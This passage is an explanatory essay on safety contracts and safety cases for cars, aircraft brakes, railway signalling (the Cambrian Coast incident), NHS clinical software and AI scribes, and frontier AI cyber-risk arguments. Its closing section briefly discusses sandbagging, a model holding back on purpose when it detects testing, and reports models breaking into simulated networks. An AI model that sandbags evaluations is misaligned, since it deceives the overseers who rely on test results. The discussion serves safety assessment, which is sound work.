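- It can change the car, for example by letting pedal messages go first. A pedal message would then wait for at most one message already on the network and arrive within 2 milliseconds. Other messages would wait longer, so the carmaker would have to check the contracts of the parts that need them.
- The supplier can change or retest the controller, to show that the brakes act within 34 milliseconds when a message takes 14. This is enough if the car's own hazard analysis allows 50 milliseconds, but not if it allows only 30.
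- The carmaker can put the camera on a separate network, or buy a different controller.

### Strong and weak contracts

A supplier that sells to many carmakers would like to promise more to the customers who can meet stricter conditions. Sljivo distinguishes two kinds of contract for this purpose. The assumption of a strong contract must hold wherever anyone uses the component. The assumption of a weak contract may fail in some cars, and the component offers the guarantee only where it holds. The brake supplier might offer these:

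| Kind | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The supply voltage is between 9 and 16 volts | The controller never brakes without a request |
| Weak | Messages arrive within 10 ms | The brakes act within 30 ms |
| Weak | Messages arrive within 20 ms | The brakes act within 40 ms |

After the camera is added, the 10-millisecond contract no longer applies but the 20-millisecond one does. A carmaker that needs braking within 50 milliseconds can work this out without contacting the supplier.

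A weak contract (A, G) is equivalent to a contract that assumes nothing and guarantees "if A, then G", so it doesn't restrict which cars can use the part. The carmaker still has to find out which weak contracts apply, because only the evidence for those belongs in the car's safety case.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Suppose instead that the supplier tested its controller on a network with little traffic and never considered late messages. The controller's contract guarantees braking within 30 milliseconds if the voltage is right. The carmaker adds the camera, checks every contract and finds no conflict.

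If the supplier wrote down the 10-millisecond limit, its contract is still true after the camera is added, but no longer applies. The contract is false if the supplier left the limit out, because the assumption holds but the guarantee fails. As with the maintenance recorder in the avionics example, comparing contracts can't reveal that one is false. Someone has to test or analyse the controller under conditions that the contract appears to allow.

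Such omissions are easy to make. Sljivo uses the example of a fuel gauge system based on one in Scania trucks. If the gauge reads too high, the truck could run out of fuel on a fast road. Sljivo explains that the signal about the engine's status should be no more than 0.3 seconds old, since an older one could distort the fuel estimate. Yet the thesis's informal sample contract for the estimating software covers the accuracy of the sensors and the size of the tank but omits the age of the signal. The contract is only an illustration, but a carmaker that used it as written would have no reason to check for delays.

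One remedy is to derive contracts from an analysis of failures. Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues, in *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, do this for an aircraft's wheel brakes, which must respond within 10 milliseconds. They start from a fault tree and turn each cause of delay into an assumption. The hydraulics may take 4 milliseconds, the control unit 4, the link between them 0.1 and the emergency mode 1, for a total of 9.1. The tree did not include the processor or the compiler, which translates source code for the processor. They added both from their own knowledge, because a change to either could alter the timings. They accept that contracts can be checked for completeness only against a particular analysis, which may itself be incomplete.

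Sljivo and colleagues also add a fallback that is simple enough to need few assumptions. A timer starts when the pedal signals arrive. If the normal or alternate brakes have produced no command after 9 milliseconds, the timer triggers the emergency brake, which takes at most 1 millisecond more. This covers unforeseen causes of delay inside the braking system. The same timer would not help the car with the new camera, where the delay comes before the pedal signals arrive, so the timer would start late too. The fallback must also be independent of the brakes it backs up, an assumption that can be hard to verify.

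### When two parts rely on each other

Two contracts may each depend on the other. Suppose the brake controller guarantees that it will send no extra messages if pedal messages arrive on time, because it asks for a repeat only when one is late. The network guarantees that messages arrive on time if no part sends extra ones. Write R for "the controller sends no extra messages" and T for "messages arrive on time":

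- T → R
- R → T

The two contracts do not establish that any message arrives on time, even though each part's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. Both contracts also hold if R and T are both false. In that case, late messages cause requests for repeats, and those requests make more messages late.

The circle is harmless if engineers can make each promise depend only on what has already happened. The controller might guarantee that if every message so far has arrived on time, it will send nothing extra in the next millisecond. The network might guarantee that if no part has sent anything extra so far, messages will arrive on time in the next millisecond. If both conditions hold when the driver starts the car, they hold a millisecond later and, by induction, in every millisecond after that.

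The proof shows only that the two parts will not start an overload themselves. Electrical interference could delay a single message, and the requests for repeats could then keep the network overloaded long after the interference has stopped. The engineers need a separate argument that the system recovers, perhaps by limiting how often the controller can request a repeat.

### Proven in use

ISO 26262 also allows a carmaker to reuse a part based on its record, using what the standard calls a "proven in use" argument. Conmy and Bate suggest that such a record could show how often the hardware fails, or that the part tolerates difficult conditions. They want the argument to state any limits on the data, and they want engineers to ask how old each piece of evidence is and which version of the part it came from.

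A good record needs a great many hours. If a part has run for T hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can claim with confidence c that its failure rate is below λ per hour only if

T ≥ −ln(1 − c) / λ

For a rate of one failure in a billion hours and 95% confidence, T is about 3 billion hours. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take about eight years to accumulate that many hours. The formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant, that someone would have noticed every failure, and that the new use resembles the old one.

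The assumption about network delay is still a problem. Even 3 billion faultless hours on networks that always delivered within 10 milliseconds would be as weak a guide to how the brake controller will work with the new camera as Ariane 4's flights were to Ariane 5. Unlike a contract, a record covers assumptions that nobody wrote down, as long as the use stays the same, because the cars on the road satisfied those too. This advantage disappears when something changes, since nobody knows which unwritten assumptions to check.

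### The railway rule

Railways have a stricter procedure for passing assumptions from a supplier to its customers. The European standard for electronic signalling, EN 50129, divides safety cases into three kinds:

| Safety case | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic product | A reusable product | A system for entering temporary speed limits |
| Generic application | A set of products for one type of use | That system combined with the computers that direct trains |
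| Specific application | One installation, in its design and as built | The signalling on a particular line |

Each case comes with application conditions, which must hold wherever anyone relies on the case. Whoever writes the next case up must either show that they have met each condition or make it a condition of their own case.

Suppose a signalling display has three conditions: the room stays below 40 °C, the display receives its data by a separate route, and staff check the screen after every restart. The engineers who design the generic application meet the second condition by building the separate route. They pass the other two on to whoever uses their design. At a particular control centre, air conditioning keeps the room below 40 °C. The operating rules require the check, and someone has to train the staff to carry it out.

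This division allows one country to reuse another's work. According to CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the new edition of EN 50129, one country's acceptance of a generic product or application can carry over to another, but acceptance of a specific installation is not meant to. Under a template from the Irish rail regulator, CRR, generic safety cases can likewise support a specific one, but only the specific one can support permission to use the system.

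The rule prevents people from silently dropping a condition as a part moves from one company to the next. It can't help with a condition that was missing at the start, and it works only if somebody writes the first safety case in the chain, which nobody did on a railway in Wales.

### The Cambrian Coast line

The Cambrian lines have no lineside signals. Instead, a computer called the Radio Block Centre sends each train instructions by radio on how far and how fast it may go. Signallers enter temporary speed limits in another system, GEST, which sends the limits to the Radio Block Centre.

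Late on 19 October 2017, the Radio Block Centre restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. The restart wiped the temporary speed limits from its memory, and GEST should have sent them again but didn't. The next morning, four trains ran without them. The fourth went at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h limit that gave people at a level crossing time to get out of the way, and its driver reported a fault. There was no accident. Someone who could see 200 metres along the track would have 24 seconds to cross before a train at 30 km/h arrived, but only 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

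*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains why nobody at the control centre noticed the loss. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, knew that GEST was not reliable enough alone, because speed limits required the highest of four safety levels and GEST was designed for the second lowest. To make up the difference, signallers compared GEST's screen with a printed list after every restart, before they let trains run.

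The check was useful only if the screen showed the limits the Radio Block Centre held. But a single piece of GEST's software both sent the limits and processed the reports that came back for the screen. When it failed, the limits did not go out, and the screen went on showing the old ones with green flags. The signallers did the check correctly but could not detect the failure from it. A corrupted database probably caused the failure, but RAIB could not confirm this because staff had deleted the data while restoring the train service.

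#### How the condition got lost

The signallers' check depended on the screen getting its data by a separate path. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and their colleagues in Spain wrote the software. No requirement mentioned a separate path, and RAIB thinks the team in Spain probably did not know one was needed.

GEST also had no generic product safety case, because its French customer, the railway company SNCF, had not asked for one. For Wales, Ansaldo used incremental safety assurance, starting from the version of GEST for a high-speed line in eastern France and examining the differences. But the French version was still changing. Before the new signalling system went into service on the French line, engineers moved the temporary limits into memory that survives a restart, because French signallers had no GEST terminal and would have had to ask the track maintenance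 staff to check the limits after each restart. The change also removed the danger, which nobody had noticed. The Welsh system kept the old memory. Ansaldo saw no need to change it, since the Welsh signallers could check the screen.

The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. It raised a complaint in its most serious category because it had not seen an independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo sent it SNCF's review of the whole French system, in which all the issues about GEST were closed, and the assessor dropped its complaint. The French design changed after that review. Network Rail, which owns the line, also reviewed the documents, but probably lacked the experience to examine them rigorously enough, according to RAIB.

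#### Would a product safety case have helped?

RAIB concluded that a product safety case, or an equivalent, would probably have exposed the flaw if people had followed the process rigorously. Hitachi STS, which now includes Ansaldo STS, told RAIB that nobody could have prepared one, because GEST runs on commercially available hardware and software. GEST's safety analysis went into the generic application case instead. RAIB did not consider this an adequate substitute, because the documents never established how reliable GEST had to be when it stored the limits and sent them again.

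RAIB is probably right, but much depends on what "rigorously" means. Ansaldo's hazard log already required the data on GEST's screen to match the data in the Radio Block Centre at all times. The project linked this requirement to a validation test that did not check it. A product safety case could have repeated the requirement and cited the same test. A reader who asked how the screen could be wrong might have changed the outcome, and the missing safety case would at least have given someone a reason to ask.

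After the incident, signallers had to enter the limits by hand after a restart and send a test train to check them. The control centre later replaced this with a second restart, during which staff check the upload with a separate data logger. This gives the check some of the independence it had lacked. Stewart (2023), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, reports that the rail regulator has closed the recommendation about Network Rail's role as a customer. The regulator closed two more recommendations in 2024 and plans no further action on any of the three.

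### Components built with machine learning

Contracts work best when the customer can measure what the supplier has assumed. Ten milliseconds is easy to measure, but a supplier of software trained on millions of images to recognise pedestrians would have to assume something like "the car's images resemble the ones in our tests". A carmaker can check the type of camera, its height above the road and the countries where it sells the car, but these are only a rough guide to whether the images are similar.

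The guarantee also differs because it covers a proportion of pedestrians, not every one. Suppose the software recognises 99.5% of pedestrians by day and 95% at night. Nine-tenths of the supplier's test images are from daytime, so the supplier measures 99.05% overall and guarantees 99% "by day and night". A carmaker then sells the software in delivery vans that do half their work after dark. The vans meet the written assumption, but the software recognises only 97.25% of pedestrians and misses almost three times the proportion it missed in the supplier's tests.

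The supplier could fix this by writing two weak contracts, one for day and one for night, which the carmaker would combine in the right proportions. But rain, glare, crowds and dirty lenses matter too. Ten such conditions, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and the supplier will have few test images for most of them.

The next part in the chain may need the software's errors to be independent, which is false for learned software. Suppose the software misses one pedestrian in ten in any single image. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in three images in a row only once in a thousand. But a person in an unusual coat may be hard to recognise in all three. Herd and colleagues' method for combining confidence suits guarantees that hold only to some degree, but it can't solve this problem because it needs independent evidence.

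Standards for individual industries are slowly catching up with machine learning. CENELEC's list of significant changes to EN 50129 in 2026 includes tests, development tools and cybersecurity, but not machine learning. This omission is only limited evidence of slow progress, because a separate railway standard covers software.

A more promising use of contracts is to limit how much depends on the learned part, as the timer does for the aircraft's brakes. A carmaker could add a simple radar system that brakes for any large object close ahead, whatever the camera software detects. Engineers could write an ordinary contract for it in terms of distance, speed and response time. But to avoid braking for harmless objects, the carmaker would have to restrict the radar system to near-certain collisions, so the pedestrian would still depend on the camera in every other situation.

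## English hospitals: the manufacturer's safety case and the hospital's

Railway engineers can often meet a supplier's conditions with equipment, such as air conditioning for a control room. When an English hospital buys software, the conditions are more often about how doctors and nurses use it. The National Health Service (NHS) divides the safety argument for such software in two. The manufacturer writes a safety case for the product, and each organisation that uses it writes another for its own clinics and staff.

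### The two standards

Two standards from the NHS's Data Coordination Board set the rules, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the hospital:

| | DCB0129 | DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | The manufacturer | Each organisation that deploys the product |
| Risks it covers | Harm to patients from the product's design and later changes | Harm to patients from installing, using, updating and removing the product in this organisation |
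| Main documents | Risk management plan, hazard log, clinical safety case report | Hazard log and clinical safety case report for local use |
| Who does the assessment | The manufacturer's clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety | The organisation's own clinical safety officer |

The manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but a hospital can't reuse another hospital's. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that each hospital has to assess the product in the circumstances of its own deployment.

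The standards cover patient records, prescribing systems and many other products, whether or not they count as medical devices. They don't cover software built into a physical device, so they wouldn't apply to the insulin pump from the earlier examples.

Both standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. Their legal basis is section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which required health organisations to "have regard to" such standards. In British law this usually means taking a standard seriously and having a good reason for any departure from it. Two later Acts changed the wording to "must comply" from July 2025 and allowed the duty to extend to IT suppliers from February 2026. But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that the duty to have regard still applies to the 2018 versions, and that future revisions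 will probably use the new powers. Another NHS England page, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, calls compliance "legally required", which is stronger than the duty to have regard.

NHS England, the body that leads the health service, began reviewing the standards in December 2024. Its public consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

### What the manufacturer hands over

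A manufacturer can reduce some risks by changing its software, but others require the hospital to act, such as by training staff or checking a screen. In *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, Shahidipour (2026) calls these actions transferred risk controls. The manufacturer must tell the hospital about them and share its safety case report, and the hospital must assess the controls and put them into practice. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, for instance, has a separate chapter on hazards transferred to the organisations that implement it.

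These controls work like the application conditions on the railway. The hospital may pass a condition on to its doctors through training or a written policy. The doctors can't pass it any further, and they can meet it only if the hospital gives them enough time.

*Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*, by Safehand, a consultancy that runs courses on the standards, reports that organisations interpret the hazard log columns "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in different ways. This can lead a hospital to count the same control twice. Suppose a manufacturer estimates that 4% of drafts contain a serious error and that a doctor's check removes 90% of them, leaving 0.4%. If the hospital copies 0.4% into its log as the initial risk and then lists the same check as its own control, it arrives at 0.04%.

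### A tool that drafts clinical notes

An ambient scribe is an AI tool that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note from the transcript. Some also write letters to patients, suggest clinical codes or fill in parts of the patient's record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists possible errors such as leaving out critical information and recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

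In an invented example, a hospital buys a scribe for its outpatient clinics. The manufacturer's safety case relies on doctors to correct the drafts, and the hospital justifies the purchase by the time that doctors will save:

| | Manufacturer's argument | Hospital's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Serious errors seldom reach the patient's record | Appointments can be shorter without harming patients |
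| Reason | A doctor checks every draft | Doctors no longer write the notes |
| Assumption | The doctor has time to check properly | The notes are at least as good as before |
| Defeater | The shorter appointment leaves too little time | Errors in the drafts go uncorrected |

Before the hospital bought the scribe, an appointment lasted 20 minutes, with 14 for the patient and 6 for writing the note. In the manufacturer's trials, doctors took 3 minutes to check a draft properly, so the scribe saves 3 minutes and the hospital could cut appointments to 17. But its managers count 5 of the 6 writing minutes as saved and cut appointments to 15, which leaves doctors 1 minute to check the draft.

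The managers have a strong incentive to do this. A three-hour clinic has room for nine appointments of 20 minutes, ten of 17 minutes or twelve of 15. Allowing time for the check reduces the gain from three extra patients to one.

The conflict is easy to miss because doctors still open every draft and press "approve". The computer's log therefore shows every note as approved, and the hospital could cite that log as evidence that it had implemented the manufacturer's control.

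A hurried check is most likely to miss omissions. If a patient mentions an allergy to penicillin and the draft leaves it out, every sentence in the draft may still be correct, so the doctor has to remember the conversation to notice the gap. Putting off checking until the end of the clinic means having to remember twelve conversations.

### When a weaker check matters

Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes themselves, so a scribe can miss things and still improve the record. Let e be the proportion of drafts with a serious error, c the proportion of those errors that doctors catch, and b the proportion of notes with a serious error when doctors write their own. The scribe makes the record safer only if

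e × (1 − c) < b, or equivalently c > 1 − b/e

Suppose 4% of the scribe's drafts contain a serious error, compared with 1% of notes that doctors write themselves. Doctors then have to catch more than 75% of the errors for the final notes to be better than their own. If they catch 90% when they have three minutes to check a draft, 0.4% of the final notes are wrong. If they have one minute with the same scribe and catch only 50%, 2% are wrong, twice the rate for notes they write themselves.

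With a more accurate scribe, doctors would need to catch a smaller share of the errors. If 2% of drafts contained errors, catching half of them would be enough to match the accuracy of the doctors' own notes. But doctors who seldom find a mistake may check less carefully, as happened with the supervision of Uber's test cars. NHS England lists this "automation bias" among the risks of scribes, along with overreliance.

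The manufacturer can also change the scribe after the hospital has assessed it. A new version might make fewer obvious mistakes, such as misspelled drug names, but more omissions. A hospital that looked only at the overall error rate could then see an improvement even if doctors caught a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Evidence that would settle it

The hospital needs to know how many errors doctors catch at each appointment length. It could randomly assign clinics to 15-minute or 20-minute appointments, with the same scribe in both. Independent reviewers would compare the recording, the draft and the final note, and count the serious errors the doctor had corrected. A third group without the scribe would show how good doctors' own notes are.

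Such a trial is feasible but laborious. It would need about 100 drafts with errors in each of the two scribe groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 75%. If 4% of drafts contain an error, each group would need 2,500 consultations. Ten doctors each seeing 12 patients a day could complete all 5,000 in about 42 working days, although the trial would have to be larger if some doctors check much better than others. The reviewers would have to listen to more than 1,100 hours of recordings.

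The hospital could save most of that work by planting known errors in drafts of simulated consultations. It would need only about 200 of them, and no real patient's record would be at risk. But doctors who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they do on a busy afternoon, so a good result would be less convincing than a bad one.

The scribe's own logs are even easier to check. A 400-word note takes about 100 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. If doctors typically approve such notes after ten seconds, they are not reading them. A longer time is weaker evidence that a doctor did read the note, because it may have been open on the screen while the doctor talked to the next patient.

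If the check turned out to be too weak, the hospital could lengthen the appointments again or set aside time for checking after each clinic. It could also choose a scribe that shows drugs and allergies from the transcript beside the draft, so that doctors depend less on memory.

### What NHS England requires of hospitals and suppliers

NHS England published its first guidance on scribes in April 2025 and later replaced it with a second version. In it, NHS England tells hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and make sure that the supplier has completed DCB0129. Staff must review and approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it. Hospitals should also audit the notes and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These duties also apply during a pilot, which can last up to four months. By the estimate above, that is long enough to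 test the doctors' checking.

The guidance includes both sides of the conflict in the invented hospital, listing a lighter workload for clinicians among the benefits and automation bias among the risks. Under the guidance, doctors should also be able to find and correct errors without slowing down significantly. That is a reasonable aim for software design, but a hospital should not take it as evidence that checking takes no time. City Health Care Partnership, which NHS England cites, uses the time its staff save as protected time for education and training. This puts much less pressure on checking than filling the time with extra appointments would.

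The doctor's check may also affect how strictly the law regulates the product. According to the guidance, a scribe that only produces transcripts, which users can easily verify, is probably not a medical device, while one that uses generative AI to write summaries probably is. Anything that makes the output harder to verify can also count towards classifying the scribe as a medical device.

NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers with their supporting evidence, which saves hospitals from collecting it separately. But the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England does only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. It does not endorse the products, so a place on the registry is not proof that a product is safe.

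### How many products have both safety cases

Nobody monitors compliance with the two standards centrally. To measure it, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Most were trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and most of the rest were boards that plan local care. Replies came from 204 organisations, and 178 of them said how many systems they used, which came to 14,747. That total counts a product used at ten trusts ten times, because each trust needs its own DCB0160 assessment.

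| Safety cases on record | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Only the manufacturer's | 8.7% |
| Only the deploying organisation's | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations did not answer every question.)

The two middle rows cover systems with only one of the two documents on record. For 8.7% of systems, the manufacturer may have transferred controls to an organisation that has no record of accepting them. For another 4.6%, the organisation assessed its own use without having the manufacturer's safety case on file.

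The often-repeated figure of more than 10,000 systems without any documented assurance is an extrapolation. Organisations that answered all the questions reported 5,982 such systems, and the researchers applied the same proportion to the rest. A missing document also doesn't prove that nobody assessed the risk. One organisation replied that suppliers should provide DCB0129 documents by default, but that it did not record them.

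Organisations also differed in which systems they counted. The trusts' totals ranged from 3 to 1,115, and one organisation counted only its "five core" record systems. Central London Community Healthcare NHS Trust's *FOI/25/360* (2025) reported both safety cases for 32 of its 48 systems. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust reported both for 11 of about 135, but its list included systems older than the requirement, and it warned that other trusts might define the scope differently. A trust that lists every system can therefore look worse than one that lists only its main ones. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) counted 30 systems but had no validated data on their safety cases.

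Even with these problems, the gap is too large for definitions to explain most of it. The median trust had both documents for only 24.5% of the systems it chose to count. Thirteen organisations reported both for every system, and the largest trust among them had 50 systems, so full compliance is possible.

### Reasons for the gaps

Some organisations told Oskrochi and colleagues that they applied the standards only to new systems and upgrades. Others waited for a serious incident before reviewing an old system, or said that suppliers had failed to provide documents when asked. In *The NHS's digital blind spot*, two of the researchers, Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), add that many clinicians did not know their legal obligations. They base this partly on their own work in the field, which gives them some commercial interest in the subject.

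Staffing is another likely reason. BMJ Group's August 2026 press release on the researchers' follow-up analysis, *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, reports that trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. This probably overstated the time available, because most officers had other duties. The average trust in the original study had 107 systems, or about 82 for each full-time officer. If each assessment took a week, an officer would need more than a year and a half to assess all 82 once, without dealing with any updates.

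The shortage gives hospitals a reason to leave old systems alone, but a clean record is weak evidence of safety if nobody would have noticed the failures. The car industry's "proven in use" argument has this weakness, and a council of clinical safety officers made the same argument in 2024 when it said that systems with many years of trouble-free use probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues cite QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. In one supplier's record system, an error in matching clinical codes gave wrong results from 2009 to 2016, and doctors had no obvious way to tell that a plausible percentage was wrong. The error affected at least 260,000 people.

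### Whether two documents add safety or only paperwork

These figures do not show that more safety cases would help. The compliance study counted documents but did not assess their quality or compare harm to patients in organisations with and without them. It reports that some safety cases are barely adapted templates, that others are out of date, and that some organisations have adopted another organisation's whole safety case without tailoring it. Clinical safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training.

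A supplier's template can make the hospital's safety case a formality. The *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, from the supplier Concentric Health, has a blank for the healthcare organisation's name. It commits the hospital to keeping its own hazard log and considering local factors, and it saves people from retyping facts that are the same everywhere. But a busy officer could fill in the name without examining the rest.

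In 2025 NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. Participants wanted to keep the two standards, and all the groups supported mandatory requirements, but participants also wanted less duplication between the standards and stronger checks on compliance. This is weak evidence that the documents improve safety, since many participants work with the standards for a living. The later public consultation asked whether other standards should replace these two, according to HTN, a health technology news site.

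I think the sceptic is right about any hospital document that repeats the manufacturer's. In the scribe example, though, the most important fact is the length of an appointment, which the manufacturer could not have known. The hospital could record the comparison on a single page that lists each control the manufacturer has transferred, what the control needs, who at the hospital provides it, and which local plans might interfere. That page would be more useful than a longer report that left out the appointment times.

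Oskrochi and colleagues propose a central database of manufacturers' safety cases and a way for trusts to share their own assessments. Sharing would help a small trust find hazards it had not thought of. It would also make it easier for trusts to copy each other's safety cases, but a safety case from a hospital with 20-minute appointments does not show that the same scribe is safe in a hospital that has cut them to 15.

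## Frontier AI: inability arguments and layers of protection

A hospital's AI scribe is safe only if doctors catch its mistakes. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, would prefer a safety argument that doesn't depend on other people. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model is safe to release because it cannot do serious harm, whoever uses it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* contrasts this with two arguments for models that could do serious harm. The developer can claim that safeguards will prevent the harm (a control argument) or that people can trust the model not to cause it (a trustworthiness argument).

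### The cyber template

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The top claim is that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it:

- Even without safeguards, the model would not make attackers more successful at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting.
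- The model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

This argument is unusually easy to combine with others because it applies "even without safeguards". If a developer also trains its model to refuse requests for help with hacking, and users find a way around the refusals, the inability argument still holds because it never relied on them. But the developer has to defend a claim about every realistic setting, including those with skilled attackers and badly defended targets.

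Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template supports the claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument connecting the two. This gap matters if the evidence is a set of failed tests, because someone has to explain why a model that failed at every attack the testers thought of could not invent another one.

### Confidence in seven components

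For *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and five colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, the method that requires every reasoning step to be deductive, to a fragment of this template. The fragment had seven components. The team asked how confident a developer must be in each one to have 95% confidence in the overall claim, and used two methods:

- Sum of doubts: the seven doubts can add up to at most 5%, so each can be at most 5% / 7, or about 0.7%.
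- Product: the seven confidences must multiply to at least 0.95, so each must be at least 0.95^(1/7), or about 0.993.

Both methods give about 99.3%. If the developer were only 95% confident in each component, its confidence in the overall claim would be 65% by the first method and 70% by the second. A complete safety case is much larger than this fragment, and if it had 70 components, the developer would need to be about 99.93% confident in each.

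Barrett's team doubts that developers can reach such figures, especially for claims about the future, like what attackers will do with a model. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all of them must be true. The team suggests that the target might be easier to reach if several different arguments supported the same claim, so that the conclusion would still have support if one failed. Developers who put several layers of protection around a model hope for the same benefit.

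A developer can also make a weaker claim, for example that the chance of a cyberattack causing more than a stated amount of damage is below a stated figure. The developer can be more confident in such a claim, but someone then has to decide what chance is acceptable. For cars and aircraft software, standards set how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves how much work is enough.

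To estimate probabilities, the team tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts reaches a joint estimate over several rounds, but used language models instead of experts. The team values this method because others can repeat it and read the reasoning. However, a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may agree because they share an error.

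### Which doubts to investigate first

The team recommends that people outside the company search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. It suggests ranking defeaters by how likely each doubt is to be right, how much it would lower confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, and how much work it would take to resolve.

An invented example shows how such a ranking might work. To keep it simple, the score leaves out the effect on the logic. It multiplies the chance that a doubt is right by the confidence lost if it is, then divides by the days of work:

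| Doubt | Chance it is right | Confidence lost if right | Work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grading program recorded some successes as failures | 5% | 40 points | 1 day | 2.0 |
| The testers gave the model poor tools | 30% | 40 points | 10 days | 1.2 |
| A skilled attacker using the model does far better than the model alone | 40% | 50 points | 60 days | 0.3 |

Checking the grading program first is efficient because it takes only a day. The doubt about skilled attackers comes last because it takes two months to investigate, but it is the most likely to be right and the most damaging. Under Assurance 2.0, the order should affect only how quickly the work goes, because developers must deal with every defeater before the case is finished, but a company with a release date might be tempted to stop after the second defeater.

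### What a failed test leaves open

When a model fails to break into a test network, the result shows only that it failed with the tools, help and time that the testers gave it, whereas a success would show that it can break in.

The time limit alone can determine a test's result. In a test that AISI reported in December 2026, the model GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 11 of its completed runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time as 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least six of the successes as failures.

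The number of runs matters too. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of failing all 12 runs of a test. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with it has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. At the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, those attempts would cost less than $17,000. Attempts on a real company would be harder to repeat, because its staff might notice the first few.

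According to Help Net Security, AISI expects the models could do better with more money to spend, better supporting software or a person guiding them. Its test did not measure how useful they would be to a human attacker. An inability argument therefore has to cover people who use the model better than the testers did, including people who use it later with new tools.

Models released later can also affect the argument. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had roughly the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An attacker could use a newer model to plan an attack and an older one to carry out parts of it, a combination that neither model's developer may have tested. But once attackers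 can freely download a stronger model, an older one adds little to what they can already do. The claim that the older model does not make them more successful then becomes easier to defend, even though that model has not changed.

A model may also fail on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists as a subject for further research in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If a model can tell that it is being tested and holds back, its results will look like inability.

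### How the strongest models outgrew the argument

At the end of 2025, an inability argument was still plausible for many kinds of cyberattack. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. A model also completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025.

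In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

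AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is reassuring about the public versions, but it does not help an inability argument, because the template's claim about conventional attacks has to hold without safeguards.

Other limits of the test are more relevant, including that no security staff were watching the network and that it was smaller and simpler than most real ones. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The test therefore did not show that they could break in from outside. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

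But Haigh was answering a different question from the developer's. To support the template's first claim, the developer has to show that the model would not help attackers in any realistic setting, including at companies with weak defences and no monitoring. For the Astra models, the developer can no longer cite failed tests as evidence. The evidence against the second claim, about novel attacks, is stronger. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the models carried out original security research, which AISI had not seen before. This is close to a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the claim is false.

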